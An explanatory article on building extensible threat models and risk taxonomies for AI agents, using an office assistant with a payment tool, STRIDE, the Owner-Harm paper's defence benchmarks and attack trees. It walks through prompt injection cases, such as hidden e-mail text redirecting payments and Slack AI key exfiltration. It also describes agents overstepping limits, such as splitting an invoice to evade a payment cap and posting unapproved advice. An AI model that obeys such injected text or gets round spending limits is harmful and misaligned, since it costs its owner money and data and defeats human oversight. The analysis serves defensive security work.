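# Extensible threat models for AI agent safety: how risk taxonomies are built and where they break down

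## What a threat model for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools, often with memory that lasts between tasks. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a folder or a bank account. A threat model is a statement of what people want to protect when they use an agent, who or what could cause harm, with which powers and by which routes, what the writers assume, and what counts as failure. It usually covers one system or one kind of system. A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of categories for sorting threats, failures or harms, and it has to work for many systems.

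Software engineers wrote threat models long before AI agents existed, but agents make the work harder because they keep gaining tools and moving into new settings. A threat model that was complete may be incomplete a few months later. Many designers therefore try to make their threat models and taxonomies extensible, meaning that new tools, settings or categories can be added without rebuilding the whole. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how threats vary with the generative model's capability, its tools and where it runs. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) described an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that equips the model with tools. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports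 that the request drew more than 80 substantive comments.

### The parts, one by one

For example, a small firm gives its accounts clerk an AI assistant that can search the clerk's e-mail and the firm's shared files, choose which items to open, and answer questions about them, but can't change anything. Some months later, the firm adds a payment tool that lets the assistant send money from the firm's account. The read-only version is enough to show the parts of a threat model.

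Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide for engineering teams, recommends identifying assets before considering attacks. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the ways to attack agents, lists four kinds of asset: sensitive data within the agent's reach, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on, and the integrity of its behaviour. For the assistant, these are the payroll file and the clerk's correspondence, the login token for the mail server, the firm's computers, and the correctness of its answers. Microsoft warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and correctness is the main asset at risk for an assistant that can only read. If it gives the wrong bank details for a supplier, a clerk who enters them on the bank's website will pay the wrong account.

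The next part of a threat model is the source of harm. NIST's request covers three sources specific to systems that contain a machine-learning model. Someone may feed the model hostile data, in training or in use. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An uncompromised model may also do damage, for instance through specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Microsoft adds people who mean no harm, such as a clerk who stops checking the answers because they are usually right.

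If the source of a threat is a person, the threat model has to include what that person knows and can reach. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attackers on four independent axes: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position runs from an outsider who can only plant content, through a legitimate but malicious user, to someone who can corrupt a component before the firm installs it. Knowledge runs from seeing only inputs and outputs to full access to the model. The goal can be to extract data, alter behaviour or disrupt service, and persistence separates a single attempt from a long campaign. A fraudster who sends the clerk one doctored e-mail is external, knows nothing about the system's internals, wants to alter its behaviour and tries once. This is close to the weakest adversary on these axes, and the firm can hardly assume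 a weaker one, since anybody can send it an e-mail.

An agent's attack surface is the set of channels through which someone can influence it. For the assistant, these are the clerk's questions, every incoming message, and every file that anyone can write to. The best-known abuse of these channels is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent will read so that it acts against its user or owner. This works because the assistant's software joins the firm's standing instructions, the clerk's question and the text of the opened e-mail into one sequence, which the model then continues. According to Microsoft, traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream. If an e-mail contains a sentence in white letters on a white background telling assistants to give a new account number for a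 certain supplier, the model may comply. Microsoft recommends marking off untrusted text and limiting the agent's powers, but still expects the model to misread intent some of the time.

A threat model also contains assumptions, and its conclusions depend on them more than it may appear. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explicitly assumes that agents are benign but fallible, that attackers act only through untrusted inputs and cannot touch the agent's code, and that the underlying infrastructure works as designed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) studies "Skills", packages that users install to extend an agent. It assumes an adversary who cannot alter the model, break encryption or force anyone to install a package, but can change a package after people have installed it. A firm that inspects every add-on once, at installation, looks safe if outsiders cannot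 modify what the agent runs. If they can change a package after installation, the same inspection can miss the attack entirely. Neither set of assumptions is wrong, but a claim of safety made under one does not carry over to the other.

The last part is the success criterion, the rule for deciding whether an attack has worked or the system has failed. Microsoft advises teams to set "never do" boundaries. A usable boundary for the assistant would be never to state an account number that differs from the one in the firm's supplier register. Two testers who have the register and the trajectory (the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results) will agree on whether that happened. They also need to agree on how many runs to make, because the same input can produce different outputs. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their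 stated goal. Even a low rate can mean many failures, because, as Microsoft points out, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide.

### When the assistant can pay

The firm would probably connect its payment tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server is a program that gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions and returns a result for each call. Connecting a server can take little more than a line in a settings file, and that step doesn't require anyone to revisit the threat model.

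The fraudster is still an outsider who knows nothing about the system's internals and can get in through the mailbox. The attack surface now also includes the payment server, because the language model reads its descriptions and results. The assets now include the money and the credential that releases it. The old success criterion is too narrow, because an assistant can pay the wrong person without stating a wrong account number.

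The largest change is to an assumption the firm may never have written down, that a person would decide whether to act on each of the assistant's answers. This was true while the assistant could only read, and the clerk might have noticed that the supplier's bank had moved abroad overnight. With the payment tool, the doctored e-mail can lead straight to a transfer, although the e-mail, the fraudster and the model are the same as before.

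The tool also makes failures much more damaging even when there is no attacker. Suppose the firm caps single payments at £5,000 and the clerk asks the assistant to settle everything due by Friday. One invoice is for £8,000, so the assistant sends two payments of £4,000. Nobody told it to get round the cap, but splitting the sum was a way to reach its goal.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls this sort of event a control incident, defined as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (The document calls these systems "super intelligence" agents, but it describes their make-up in nearly the same words NIST used in January.) Uninstructed means that neither the operator nor any adversary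 directed the action, and unauthorised financial transactions are among the examples. Actions that follow from a prompt injection count as instructed, so the two payments of £4,000 would belong to a different category if a hidden sentence in an e-mail had asked for them. The bank statement would look the same in either case, so only the agent's trajectory could show which had happened.

Some cases fall in between. For example, an assistant might pay one invoice twice because one copy was in the mailbox and another was in the shared files. No attacker was involved, and the assistant did not evade a cap. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it breached an "implicit" policy, which the definition also covers.

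### STRIDE, the older model for software

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft paper that gave product teams six types of threat to look for at the design stage. Their initials spell STRIDE: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and then being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, calls the paper revolutionary because it was the first to structure the process of finding threats. Earlier papers, including Shostack's own, mostly presented what experts had already thought of.

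STRIDE covers a fair number of the threats to the office assistant. A forged message from the director is spoofing, an altered invoice is tampering, and a leaked payroll file is information disclosure. Kohnfelder and Garg list running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process as one sign of elevation of privilege. Prompt injection is similar, because the model obeys a sentence in an e-mail and acts with the firm's authority.

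Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources, so their definition includes accidents. But the split invoice fits under one of the six headings only if we stretch that heading's meaning, because the payments came from the right account holder, went into the log, stayed within the permission that the tool enforces, and disclosed nothing.

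The paper closes with threats that software alone cannot fully address, including privilege misuse, as when someone with administrator's rights browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. In 1999 this was a lapse for company policy to deal with, but an assistant that can make payments and opens e-mail from strangers routinely combines privileges with untrusted content.

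### How people build a taxonomy

STRIDE also shows how to build a set of categories top-down, from principles. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a later article, matches its six threats with six properties that a secure system should have: authentication, integrity, non-repudiation, confidentiality, availability and authorisation. Each threat is the loss of one property. This approach lets people name a threat before anyone has seen a case of it. The other approach is to work bottom-up from incidents or published attacks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) repeatedly coded a corpus of threats and merged overlapping descriptions until a framework emerged. Categories built this way are based on real cases, but they miss whatever the people collecting the cases overlooked, and a corpus of attacks will contain few cases of split invoices.

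The categories can be arranged in a single tree or along several axes. In a tree, every case follows one path from the root to a leaf. With several axes, a case gets a label on each, as in the survey's four questions about the adversary, and AgentDoG later shows how such labelling works in practice. (Attack trees, which come up with MATRA, are different because they break one attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it.) The arrangement affects how easily the taxonomy can be extended. A new leaf leaves the rest of a tree unchanged, but a distinction that applies across the whole tree, such as whether an attacker was present, has to be added to every branch. With axes, the same distinction requires only one more axis, though all the old cases then have to be labelled on it. A third possibility is to keep the structure and add another way to look up its contents. The draft *Adversarial Machine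 Learning* that NIST (2026) released for comment in November arranges attacks in a hierarchy that includes the stage of a system's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it now has a separate index for attacks on agents.

Builders must also decide whether categories may overlap. If categories exclude one another, each case counts once and the totals add up, but real attacks often fit several categories. Kohnfelder and Garg noted that elevation of privilege can enable tampering. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* permits several labels on each of its four dimensions, so an analyst can label every stage of an attack that enters through an e-mail, passes through memory and ends in a payment.

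### What makes a taxonomy good

The standard answer in information-systems research comes from Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They had looked at 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that many gave little account of how their makers had arrived at the categories. Their own definition is strict. A taxonomy is a set of dimensions

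$$T = \{D_1, \dots, D_n\}, \qquad D_i = \{C_{i1}, \dots, C_{ik_i}\}, \quad k_i \geq 2,$$

in which every object has exactly one characteristic $C_{ij}$ on each dimension $D_i$. The characteristics of a dimension must therefore exclude one another and, between them, leave nothing out.

By this standard, a scheme that allows several labels per item is not a taxonomy. Turning each label into a separate yes-or-no dimension fixes this, but ten labels then produce 1,024 possible combinations, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

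Nickerson and colleagues say a useful taxonomy must have five qualities. It must be concise enough to grasp, robust (it has enough dimensions to tell the objects apart), comprehensive (every known object has a place), extendible (new dimensions and characteristics can be added when new kinds of object appear), and explanatory (people can learn something about an object from its place). They concede that conciseness and robustness can conflict. They also call the five qualities necessary but not sufficient. On sufficiency, they can say only that a taxonomy is useful if others use it, which they admit is circular.

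The taxonomy is built in repeated passes. Users first decide what it is for and derive from that purpose a "meta-characteristic", the one broad feature from which all the others must follow. They also choose the conditions for stopping. In each pass, they work either from a sample of objects up to dimensions or from a proposed dimension down to objects, then check the stopping conditions. The objective conditions are that the last pass added, merged or split nothing, that every characteristic has at least one object under it, and that a representative sample of objects has been examined. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy has each of the five qualities. For conciseness, the suggested number of dimensions is about seven, give or take two.

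Their worked example resembles the story of the office assistant. They classify mobile applications by how users interact with them. The first pass covers voice calls, messaging and television, and produces two dimensions, timing and the direction in which information flows. In the second pass, they consider an application for buying things. Neither dimension captures the purchase, so they add a third for whether an application is transactional. They stop after six passes, with seven dimensions and fifteen kinds of application, because the last three kinds required nothing new.

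The stopping rule therefore shows only that the categories cover the cases someone thought to examine, and a single new tool can reopen the question of whether they are complete. One of the objective conditions also suits threats somewhat poorly. It requires dropping any characteristic that has no object under it unless one can be found, but a category of harm that has not happened yet may be the one most worth keeping.

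It is doubtful how well the method works when other researchers use it. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, analysed 164 taxonomy articles and found that about two-thirds of the taxonomies published since 2013 followed the method. However, researchers applied it inconsistently and rarely evaluated the resulting taxonomies. The paper also cites a complaint that the ending conditions are hard to apply in practice.

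### Precision, coverage and three ways to extend

Suppose the firm now wants to test the assistant with its payment tool and counts it as a failure if money goes to any payee who is not on the approved list. Two testers with the list and the bank statement will always reach the same verdict, and attack success rates can be compared from month to month. But the split invoice passes, because the supplier was on the list. The invoice paid twice also passes, as does a payment to an approved supplier with salary figures in the reference line.

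The firm could instead define failure as the assistant harming the firm's finances or reputation. This would cover all three cases, along with others that nobody has imagined, but the verdict would depend on the tester. One tester would mark down a payment made three weeks early because it cost the firm interest, while another would approve of it because it pleased the supplier.

A precise definition lets different people reach the same verdict but may exclude harms that its writers did not foresee, while a broad category includes those harms but leaves the verdict to judgement. The cases in the following sections illustrate this trade-off. A firm can combine the two approaches by using exact rules for known failures and a residual category for human review, but then the numbers from the two parts do not mean the same thing. "Coverage" can also mean either the share of relevant threats that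 a taxonomy names or the share that a test suite exercises, and a taxonomy can name many threats that have never been tested.

Few people dispute that threat models need updating. Microsoft tells teams to review theirs often, and NIST (2026) has reported a mathematical proof, in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. But a firm can extend its threat model in several ways. It can add a category, such as "evasion of a spending limit". This lets the firm name split invoices and record them in its statistics, but provides no evidence of how often the assistant splits them. The firm can also add a test, such as giving the assistant an £8,000 invoice under a £5,000 cap. This provides evidence of how often the assistant splits the invoice in that one case, but leaves the categories unchanged.

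An extension to a threat model can also remove the assumption that a person checks the assistant's answers before they take effect. This edit may be only one line, but it changes how earlier test results should be judged. For example, if the assistant repeated a false account number and the tester recorded a minor fault because the clerk would have caught it, that result needs to be reassessed.

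## Owner-Harm: damage to the deploying organisation, defined in formulas

Many safety tests for AI agents check whether someone could use an agent to hurt other people. One of the best known, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), contains 110 malicious tasks, ten for each of 11 categories of harm: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. In one task, the user tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. In the harmless version, the user asks it to report a lost passport to a consulate. The wrongdoer is always the user, so the categories don't obviously cover a firm's own assistant sending the payroll file to a stranger.

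In *Owner-Harm* (April 2026), Zhang and Jiang propose a threat model in which the victim is the organisation that deploys the agent. Their formula is meant to give a definite verdict for any agent and any tool. They also sort the harm into eight categories and report an experiment in which one defence system caught every malicious AgentHarm task but only 4 of 27 attacks that they count as harm to owners.

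### The agent, the owner and the loss

Zhang and Jiang write an agent as

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle M, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{E}, \pi \rangle,$$

where $M$ is the language model, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tools, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of states the agent's surroundings can be in, and $\pi$ the policy by which the agent chooses actions. A run is a sequence of actions $\vec{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that takes the surroundings from a state $s_0$ to a state $s'$. For the office assistant, a state would include the bank balance, the contents of the mailbox, and who knows which passwords.

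The owner $\mathcal{O}$ is whoever deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and answers for what it does. Each owner has a set of resources $R_\mathcal{O}$, a trust boundary $\mathcal{B}_\mathcal{O}$ that marks off authorised interactions, and a utility function $U_\mathcal{O}$, which gives every state a number that is higher the better the state is for the owner. A run causes owner-harm if and only if

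$$U_\mathcal{O}(s_0) - U_\mathcal{O}(s') > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{cause}(a_i,\, s_0 \to s') \text{ for some } a_i.$$

In words, owner-harm occurs when the owner is worse off after the run than before it and at least one of the agent's actions was a near or remote cause of the change. The harm is direct if the agent was the proximate (nearest) cause, and indirect if an adversary manipulated the agent's policy, as in prompt injection.

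These two forms overlap. When a doctored e-mail leads the assistant to pay a fraudster, the harm is direct because the assistant makes the transfer, and indirect because the fraudster manipulated it. Other cases fit neither form, including one that Zhang and Jiang use to motivate their proposal. In March 2026, according to The Information, an engineer at Meta had an in-house agent analyse a technical question from an internal forum, and the agent posted its advice there without approval. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that a second employee followed the advice, which opened systems with sensitive data to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours. The agent was only a remote cause, and there was no adversary. Zhang and Jiang describe the post itself as exposing the data, which would make the harm direct, but the second employee exposed the data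 by following the advice.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Suppose an agent earns the firm £500 and, in the same run, leaks a password, which costs the firm £200. The firm ends the run £300 better off, so under the formula there is no owner-harm, although almost any firm would say the leak had harmed it. The same leak in a separate run would count as owner-harm. The result therefore depends on how someone divides the agent's work into runs. It also depends on timing. A stolen password may cost the firm nothing until a thief uses it a month later, in which case the owner's utility falls by the end of the run only if the owner already treats exposure as a loss.

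The formula can also classify a helpful action as harm. An agent that sells shares in a falling market may lose its owner £100 when waiting would have lost £1,000. The sale still counts as owner-harm, because the owner has less than before and the sale was a cause of the new state. The causal condition is also too weak, since it requires the action to be a cause of the change in state, not of the loss. If the assistant files a document while the pound falls, both conditions hold.

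The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, according to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been had the agent not acted. This works for the shares but not for the password. Without the agent, the firm would have had neither the £500 nor the leak, so it is still £300 better off. The outcome has to be compared with the same job done without the leak.

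*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) provides a way to make that comparison. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes the utility of the outcome to fall below a default, where causation is always judged against a specific alternative event. Leaking the password rather than keeping it secret leaves the firm with £300 rather than £500. This is harm if the default is £500, the value of the job done properly, but not if the default is zero. People can disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider this a merit of their definition because it shows what the dispute is about. In their example, a hospital's diagnostic system is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with what its policy could have achieved.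 *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly includes a baseline decision explicitly in its measure of the harm an AI agent is expected to cause.

A test can apply the same idea without a utility function. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a language-model judge compares what the attacker wants with the proper result of the user's task. The judge must find both a difference between the two and a concrete loss in one of several categories, such as financial or privacy harm. This test would flag the leaked password however much the agent had earned. But somebody has to write down the proper result for every task, which Zhang and Jiang's formula seems to avoid.

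### Eight categories and the cases behind them

| Category | What the agent does | Case or pattern offered |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Credential leak | Gives away passwords, keys or tokens | Slack AI, August 2024 |
| C2 Infrastructure exposure | Misconfigures or reveals networks and cloud permissions | Generated code that exposes production databases |
| C3 Privacy exposure | Sends personal or confidential data to unauthorised people | Microsoft 365 Copilot, dated January 2024 |
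| C4 Inner circle leak | Reveals client lists, partnerships or strategy | Samsung staff pasting source code into ChatGPT, April 2023 |
| C5 Asset destruction | Irreversibly deletes or corrupts data | Coding agents deleting production folders |
| C6 Exfiltration via tools | Uses permitted tools as a hidden channel for data | Microsoft 365 Copilot and invisible characters, 2024 |
| C7 Hijacking | Acts under an adversary's lasting control | False entries in the memory of the agent AutoGPT, 2024–2025 |
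| C8 Unauthorised autonomy | Takes consequential actions without the required confirmation | Air Canada's chatbot, February 2024 |

Zhang and Jiang say that every category is based on documented incidents, but they label only four (C1, C3, C6 and C8) as real cases and the other four as patterns. Three of the four real cases are demonstrations by security researchers, not thefts. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the researchers planted an instruction in a public Slack channel. When a user asked Slack AI for a key stored in a private channel, the answer contained a link with the key inside it, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) describes an attack that could start from an e-mail, a Teams message or a calendar invitation. The company presented it in August 2024, not January. The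 invisible characters come from Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), which describes hiding them in links that a user had to click. Zhang and Jiang write that the data left through images, but Microsoft had already closed that route. A demonstration is good evidence that a route exists, which is enough for a threat model, but it can't show how often anyone uses it.

The fourth case did cost an owner money, though it fits its category poorly. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a bereaved customer that they could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. The chatbot gave a wrong answer rather than taking an action that needed someone's confirmation, and the customer bore the loss until the tribunal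 made the airline pay. The Samsung case is further from the definition because the employees pasted the code themselves, so there is no agent action $a_i$ to serve as the cause.

The eight categories do not follow from the formula, which contains only one quantity, the owner's utility. C1, C3 and C4 concern what leaks, C6 the route, C7 who controls the agent, and C8 a missing permission. An agent that makes a profitable trade without asking falls under C8 but causes no owner-harm. Conversely, if the office assistant pays an invoice twice, the firm is worse off, but no category is about losing money. C8 would fit only if the payment needed a confirmation that the assistant skipped. Zhang and Jiang allow one incident to belong to several categories, which helps classify the Slack case (C1 and arguably C6) but not the invoice.

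Owner-Harm also compares its eight categories with four earlier frameworks, including AgentHarm and the top-ten list for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation. By the paper's own count, only C4 is absent from all four. Its contribution is mostly its point of view, which treats the deploying owner as the victim.

### What a classifier cannot know

The main argument for a separate threat model is that the same action can hurt one owner and not another:

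$$\exists\, c, \mathcal{O}_1, \mathcal{O}_2 : \mathrm{Harmful}(c, \mathcal{O}_1) \land \neg\, \mathrm{Harmful}(c, \mathcal{O}_2).$$

Here $c$ is the content of the action. Sending a price list to an outside address is routine if the address belongs to the firm's accountant and a leak if it belongs to a competitor. To tell the two apart, a defence needs information on which resources belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with them, and which actions the owner allows without confirmation. Even a single owner's boundary may change. *ATrust* (2026) describes a defence that updates it during a task, on the grounds that trust in an outside instruction depends on the user's intent, earlier interactions and the task's progress.

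Zhang and Jiang then state, without proof, that any classifier that sees only the content of an action will produce false negatives (missed harms) in cases where harm depends on the owner's context. This is false as worded, because a classifier that flags every action misses nothing. A classifier without context must still give $\mathcal{O}_1$ and $\mathcal{O}_2$ the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be a false alarm rather than a missed harm.

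The argument also doesn't establish how many mistakes to expect. If an action would harm a share $q$ of the owners whose agents might take it, the best verdict without context is wrong for a share $\min(q, 1-q)$ of them. For e-mailing passwords to a stranger, $q$ is close to 1, so the content is nearly enough to judge the action. For a payment of ordinary size to a plausible supplier, $q$ is tiny, so the best verdict is to allow the payment, which is wrong only in the few cases of fraud. Experiments are needed to measure how much context matters in practice.

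### One defence system, two benchmarks and a control

Zhang and Jiang tested their own system, Nous, which checks an agent's actions in four layers. It has 46 fixed rules that block known bad patterns, a filter that approves trivial actions, a language model that judges the rest by majority vote, and six more fixed rules that inspect files and sequences of tool calls for signs of an attack.

On AgentHarm, Nous flagged all 176 harmful cases and none of the 176 harmless ones. The second benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), supplies 27 goals that an attacker might pursue through prompt injection. Nous stopped 1 of the 27 with its first set of rules alone and 4 with all its layers (14.8%, 95% confidence interval 5.9% to 32.5%). The language model caught the three extra attacks by detecting passport details and bank account numbers going to an adversary, and a batch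 of transfers to an adversary's account. The rules that inspect files caught no additional attacks, because these attacks work through e-mail and payment tools and leave no suspicious file.

For some of the 27 goals, a system like Nous has nothing to block. One, as worded in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, is to make the agent say that the user should "absolutely visit" a certain hotel, which involves no tool call. Others are payments of a plausible amount to a plausible payee, where content helps least.

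The fall from 100% to 14.8% does not by itself show that harm to owners is much harder to detect than ordinary crime, because the gap shrank from 85.2 percentage points to 3.4 in a control that Zhang and Jiang ran. They asked qwen-turbo, a general language model, whether each planned action was potentially harmful to the user, without giving it examples or special training. It flagged 62.7% of the harmful AgentHarm cases and 16 of the 27 AgentDojo goals, or 59.3%. (The counts they report for AgentHarm, 110 of 176, give 62.5%.)

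Zhang and Jiang attribute the gap between the main result and the control to rules tied to particular tool names. They had derived the fixed rules in Nous from patterns in AgentHarm, where an agent runs shell commands and reads files, and those rules do not cover AgentDojo tools such as `send_money` and `send_email`. The 100% is therefore a score on the kind of material the rules came from. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes the same weakness in fixed rules generally, which are precise on the threats their writers had in mind but limited in a way that adding more rules cannot fix. This is a serious problem for a firm that keeps adding tools, because a defence can go from excellent to nearly useless when a new tool has a different name.

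But the control has problems too. On AgentDojo, qwen-turbo read the attacker's goal in words, whereas Nous had to judge the agent's actions. "Send as much money as possible to" an attacker's account is much easier to recognise as harmful than a transfer of £400. The question also named the user as the victim. In AgentHarm the user is the wrongdoer, so a model that answered "no" about the fake passport could be taking the question literally. In AgentDojo the user is under attack, and may or may not be the owner. Both choices would tend to narrow the gap. With only 27 goals, a score of 59.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 75%.

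A small follow-up suggests that the first of these problems is large. When Zhang and Jiang gave the general model only the tool's name and parameters, its score on 12 AgentDojo tasks fell to 8.3%, which is one task and no better than Nous. They also report 30% on 15 AgentHarm scenarios, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios. They take the drop as evidence that detection depends on context, which seems right. The control therefore shows that these attacks are recognisable once someone has spelled out the attacker's aim, but a deployed defence can't count on having that information.

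In another pilot, they also showed Nous the user's request, expecting it to catch more, but it caught one of 12 tasks (8.3%). They conclude that adding the text of the request is not enough, and that a defence must be built to compare the request with the action. That may well be true, but on 12 tasks the difference between 14.8% and 8.3% is less than one task.

Zhang and Jiang's comparison of Nous with an existing defence is doubtful. They write that AgentDojo's tool filter, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted content, achieved about 14.8% safety on the banking tasks, and that Nous therefore matched it. Debenedetti and colleagues call the filter particularly effective and report that it lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, which means that more than nine in ten attacks failed.

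### Three hundred scenarios by one annotator

Zhang and Jiang also built a test around their own categories, with 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios. They acknowledge that it is not a held-out test, since the first author wrote it after tuning Nous. The same author labelled every scenario alone. Without the final layer of rules, Nous caught 226 of the 300 harmful scenarios (75.3%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 150 harmless ones. It caught every credential leak and privacy exposure but only 57.1% of exfiltration via tools and 43.3% of hijackings.

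Adding the final layer raised the total to 256, or 85.3%. All 30 extra catches were hijackings, where detection rose from 43.3% to 93.3%. Zhang and Jiang say that in those 30 scenarios the injected text had fooled the language model, while the fixed rules found traces of the attack in a file. This is a sensible reason to combine the two methods. However, the layer caught nothing extra on AgentDojo, which other people wrote, so the 93.3% mainly shows that the rules match the kind of hijacking their author had in mind.

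Zhang and Jiang also ran Nous alongside an older rule-based system in a working deployment for 11 days, on 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older system had passed. A sample of these flags held up on review, but the reviewer was again the first author, who knew the verdicts.

None of these experiments assigns a utility to any state, so the formula was not used in the scoring. To supply the missing context, Zhang and Jiang suggest an "owner context manifest" that would list, for both the agent and its defences, what the owner has, whom the owner trusts and what needs no confirmation. For the office assistant, it could include the supplier register and the £5,000 cap on payments. It would not include a utility function, so a tester would still be checking for breaches of the owner's rules, not for a fall in the owner's welfare.

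### Sorting 27 tasks

To report the AgentDojo results by type of harm, Zhang and Jiang labelled each of the 27 goals as financial harm, privacy breach, operational harm, credential leak, reputational harm or other. Only credential leak and privacy breach have clear counterparts among C1 to C8, so most of the AgentDojo results can't be compared with those for the 300 scenarios. Financial harm, which the eight categories lack, is the largest group.

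The text and the table of results also give different counts, though both are supposed to describe the same 27 goals. In the text, eight goals are financial, all of them among the nine banking goals, but the table has ten. The privacy goals in the text include six of the seven travel goals and at least one each from the office and Slack tasks, for a total of at least eight, but the table has six.

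The travel tasks may explain the difference. Debenedetti and colleagues give booking the most expensive hotel in Paris as an example of an attacker's goal in these tasks, and Inspect Evals lists another unwanted hotel booking. Both fit financial harm more naturally than privacy. If two such goals were moved from privacy to financial harm, the numbers could agree, although Zhang and Jiang do not say that this happened. The formula can't settle the question because it only tests whether the owner is worse off, and the categories come with no rule for choosing when two fit. If labels can shift between the text and the table for 27 short, public tasks, they could also shift for the 300 scenarios, and with a single annotator nobody can tell how many did.

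## MATRA: attack trees for a single deployed agent

With Owner-Harm's formula, a firm can work out that a doctored e-mail left it worse off, but not how the e-mail led to the loss, so the formula doesn't help it decide where to put a defence. Attack trees describe how an attack can lead to harm. The root, at the top of the tree, is a harmful goal, and below it are the ways to reach that goal. The analyst breaks these into smaller steps until each is simple enough to rate.

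Attack trees became well known through Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), though Weiss had borrowed the idea from reliability engineering in 1991, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). In Schneier's example, a thief can get into a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it can be opened later. These alternatives sit under an OR node, which succeeds if any of them does. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in and the owner must say it aloud, so these two steps sit under an AND node, which succeeds only if both do.

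The analyst gives each lowest step (a leaf) a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring thugs to make threats, which costs $60,000. Defending one route therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack only up to the cost of the next-cheapest route.

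### Probabilities on a tree

The values can also be probabilities. If steps succeed independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, then

$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k, \qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

The OR rule assumes that the attacker tries every alternative.

Take the office assistant again, with numbers invented for illustration. The root is "a doctored e-mail costs the firm data or money". On the only route drawn so far, the injection lands (0.3), the assistant's software allows the tool call that opens the payroll file (0.5), and the data can leave the firm (0.8). The chance that all three steps succeed is

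$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.12.$$

A network sandbox, which limits the connections a program can open, might cut the last step's value to 0.1. That would lower the result to 0.015, an eighth of what it was before.

Multiplying is correct even for dependent steps if each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, but people often estimate the steps separately. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, found that malicious content could switch off the security features of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer. If a successful injection disables the office assistant's sandbox half the time, the probability that the data can leave is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. The chance for the whole route is then 0.0675, more than four times the firm's estimate.

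Now add the payment tool. The same doctored e-mail can ask for a transfer, which succeeds 0.4 of the time once the injection has landed, so this route also has a probability of 0.12. Without the sandbox, treating the two routes as independent gives

$$1 - (1-0.12)(1-0.12) \approx 0.226.$$

This is too high, because both routes start with the same injection and fail together if it fails. The analyst should count that step once. After it, the data route succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and so does the payment route, which gives

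$$0.3 \times \big(1 - (1-0.4)(1-0.4)\big) = 0.192.$$

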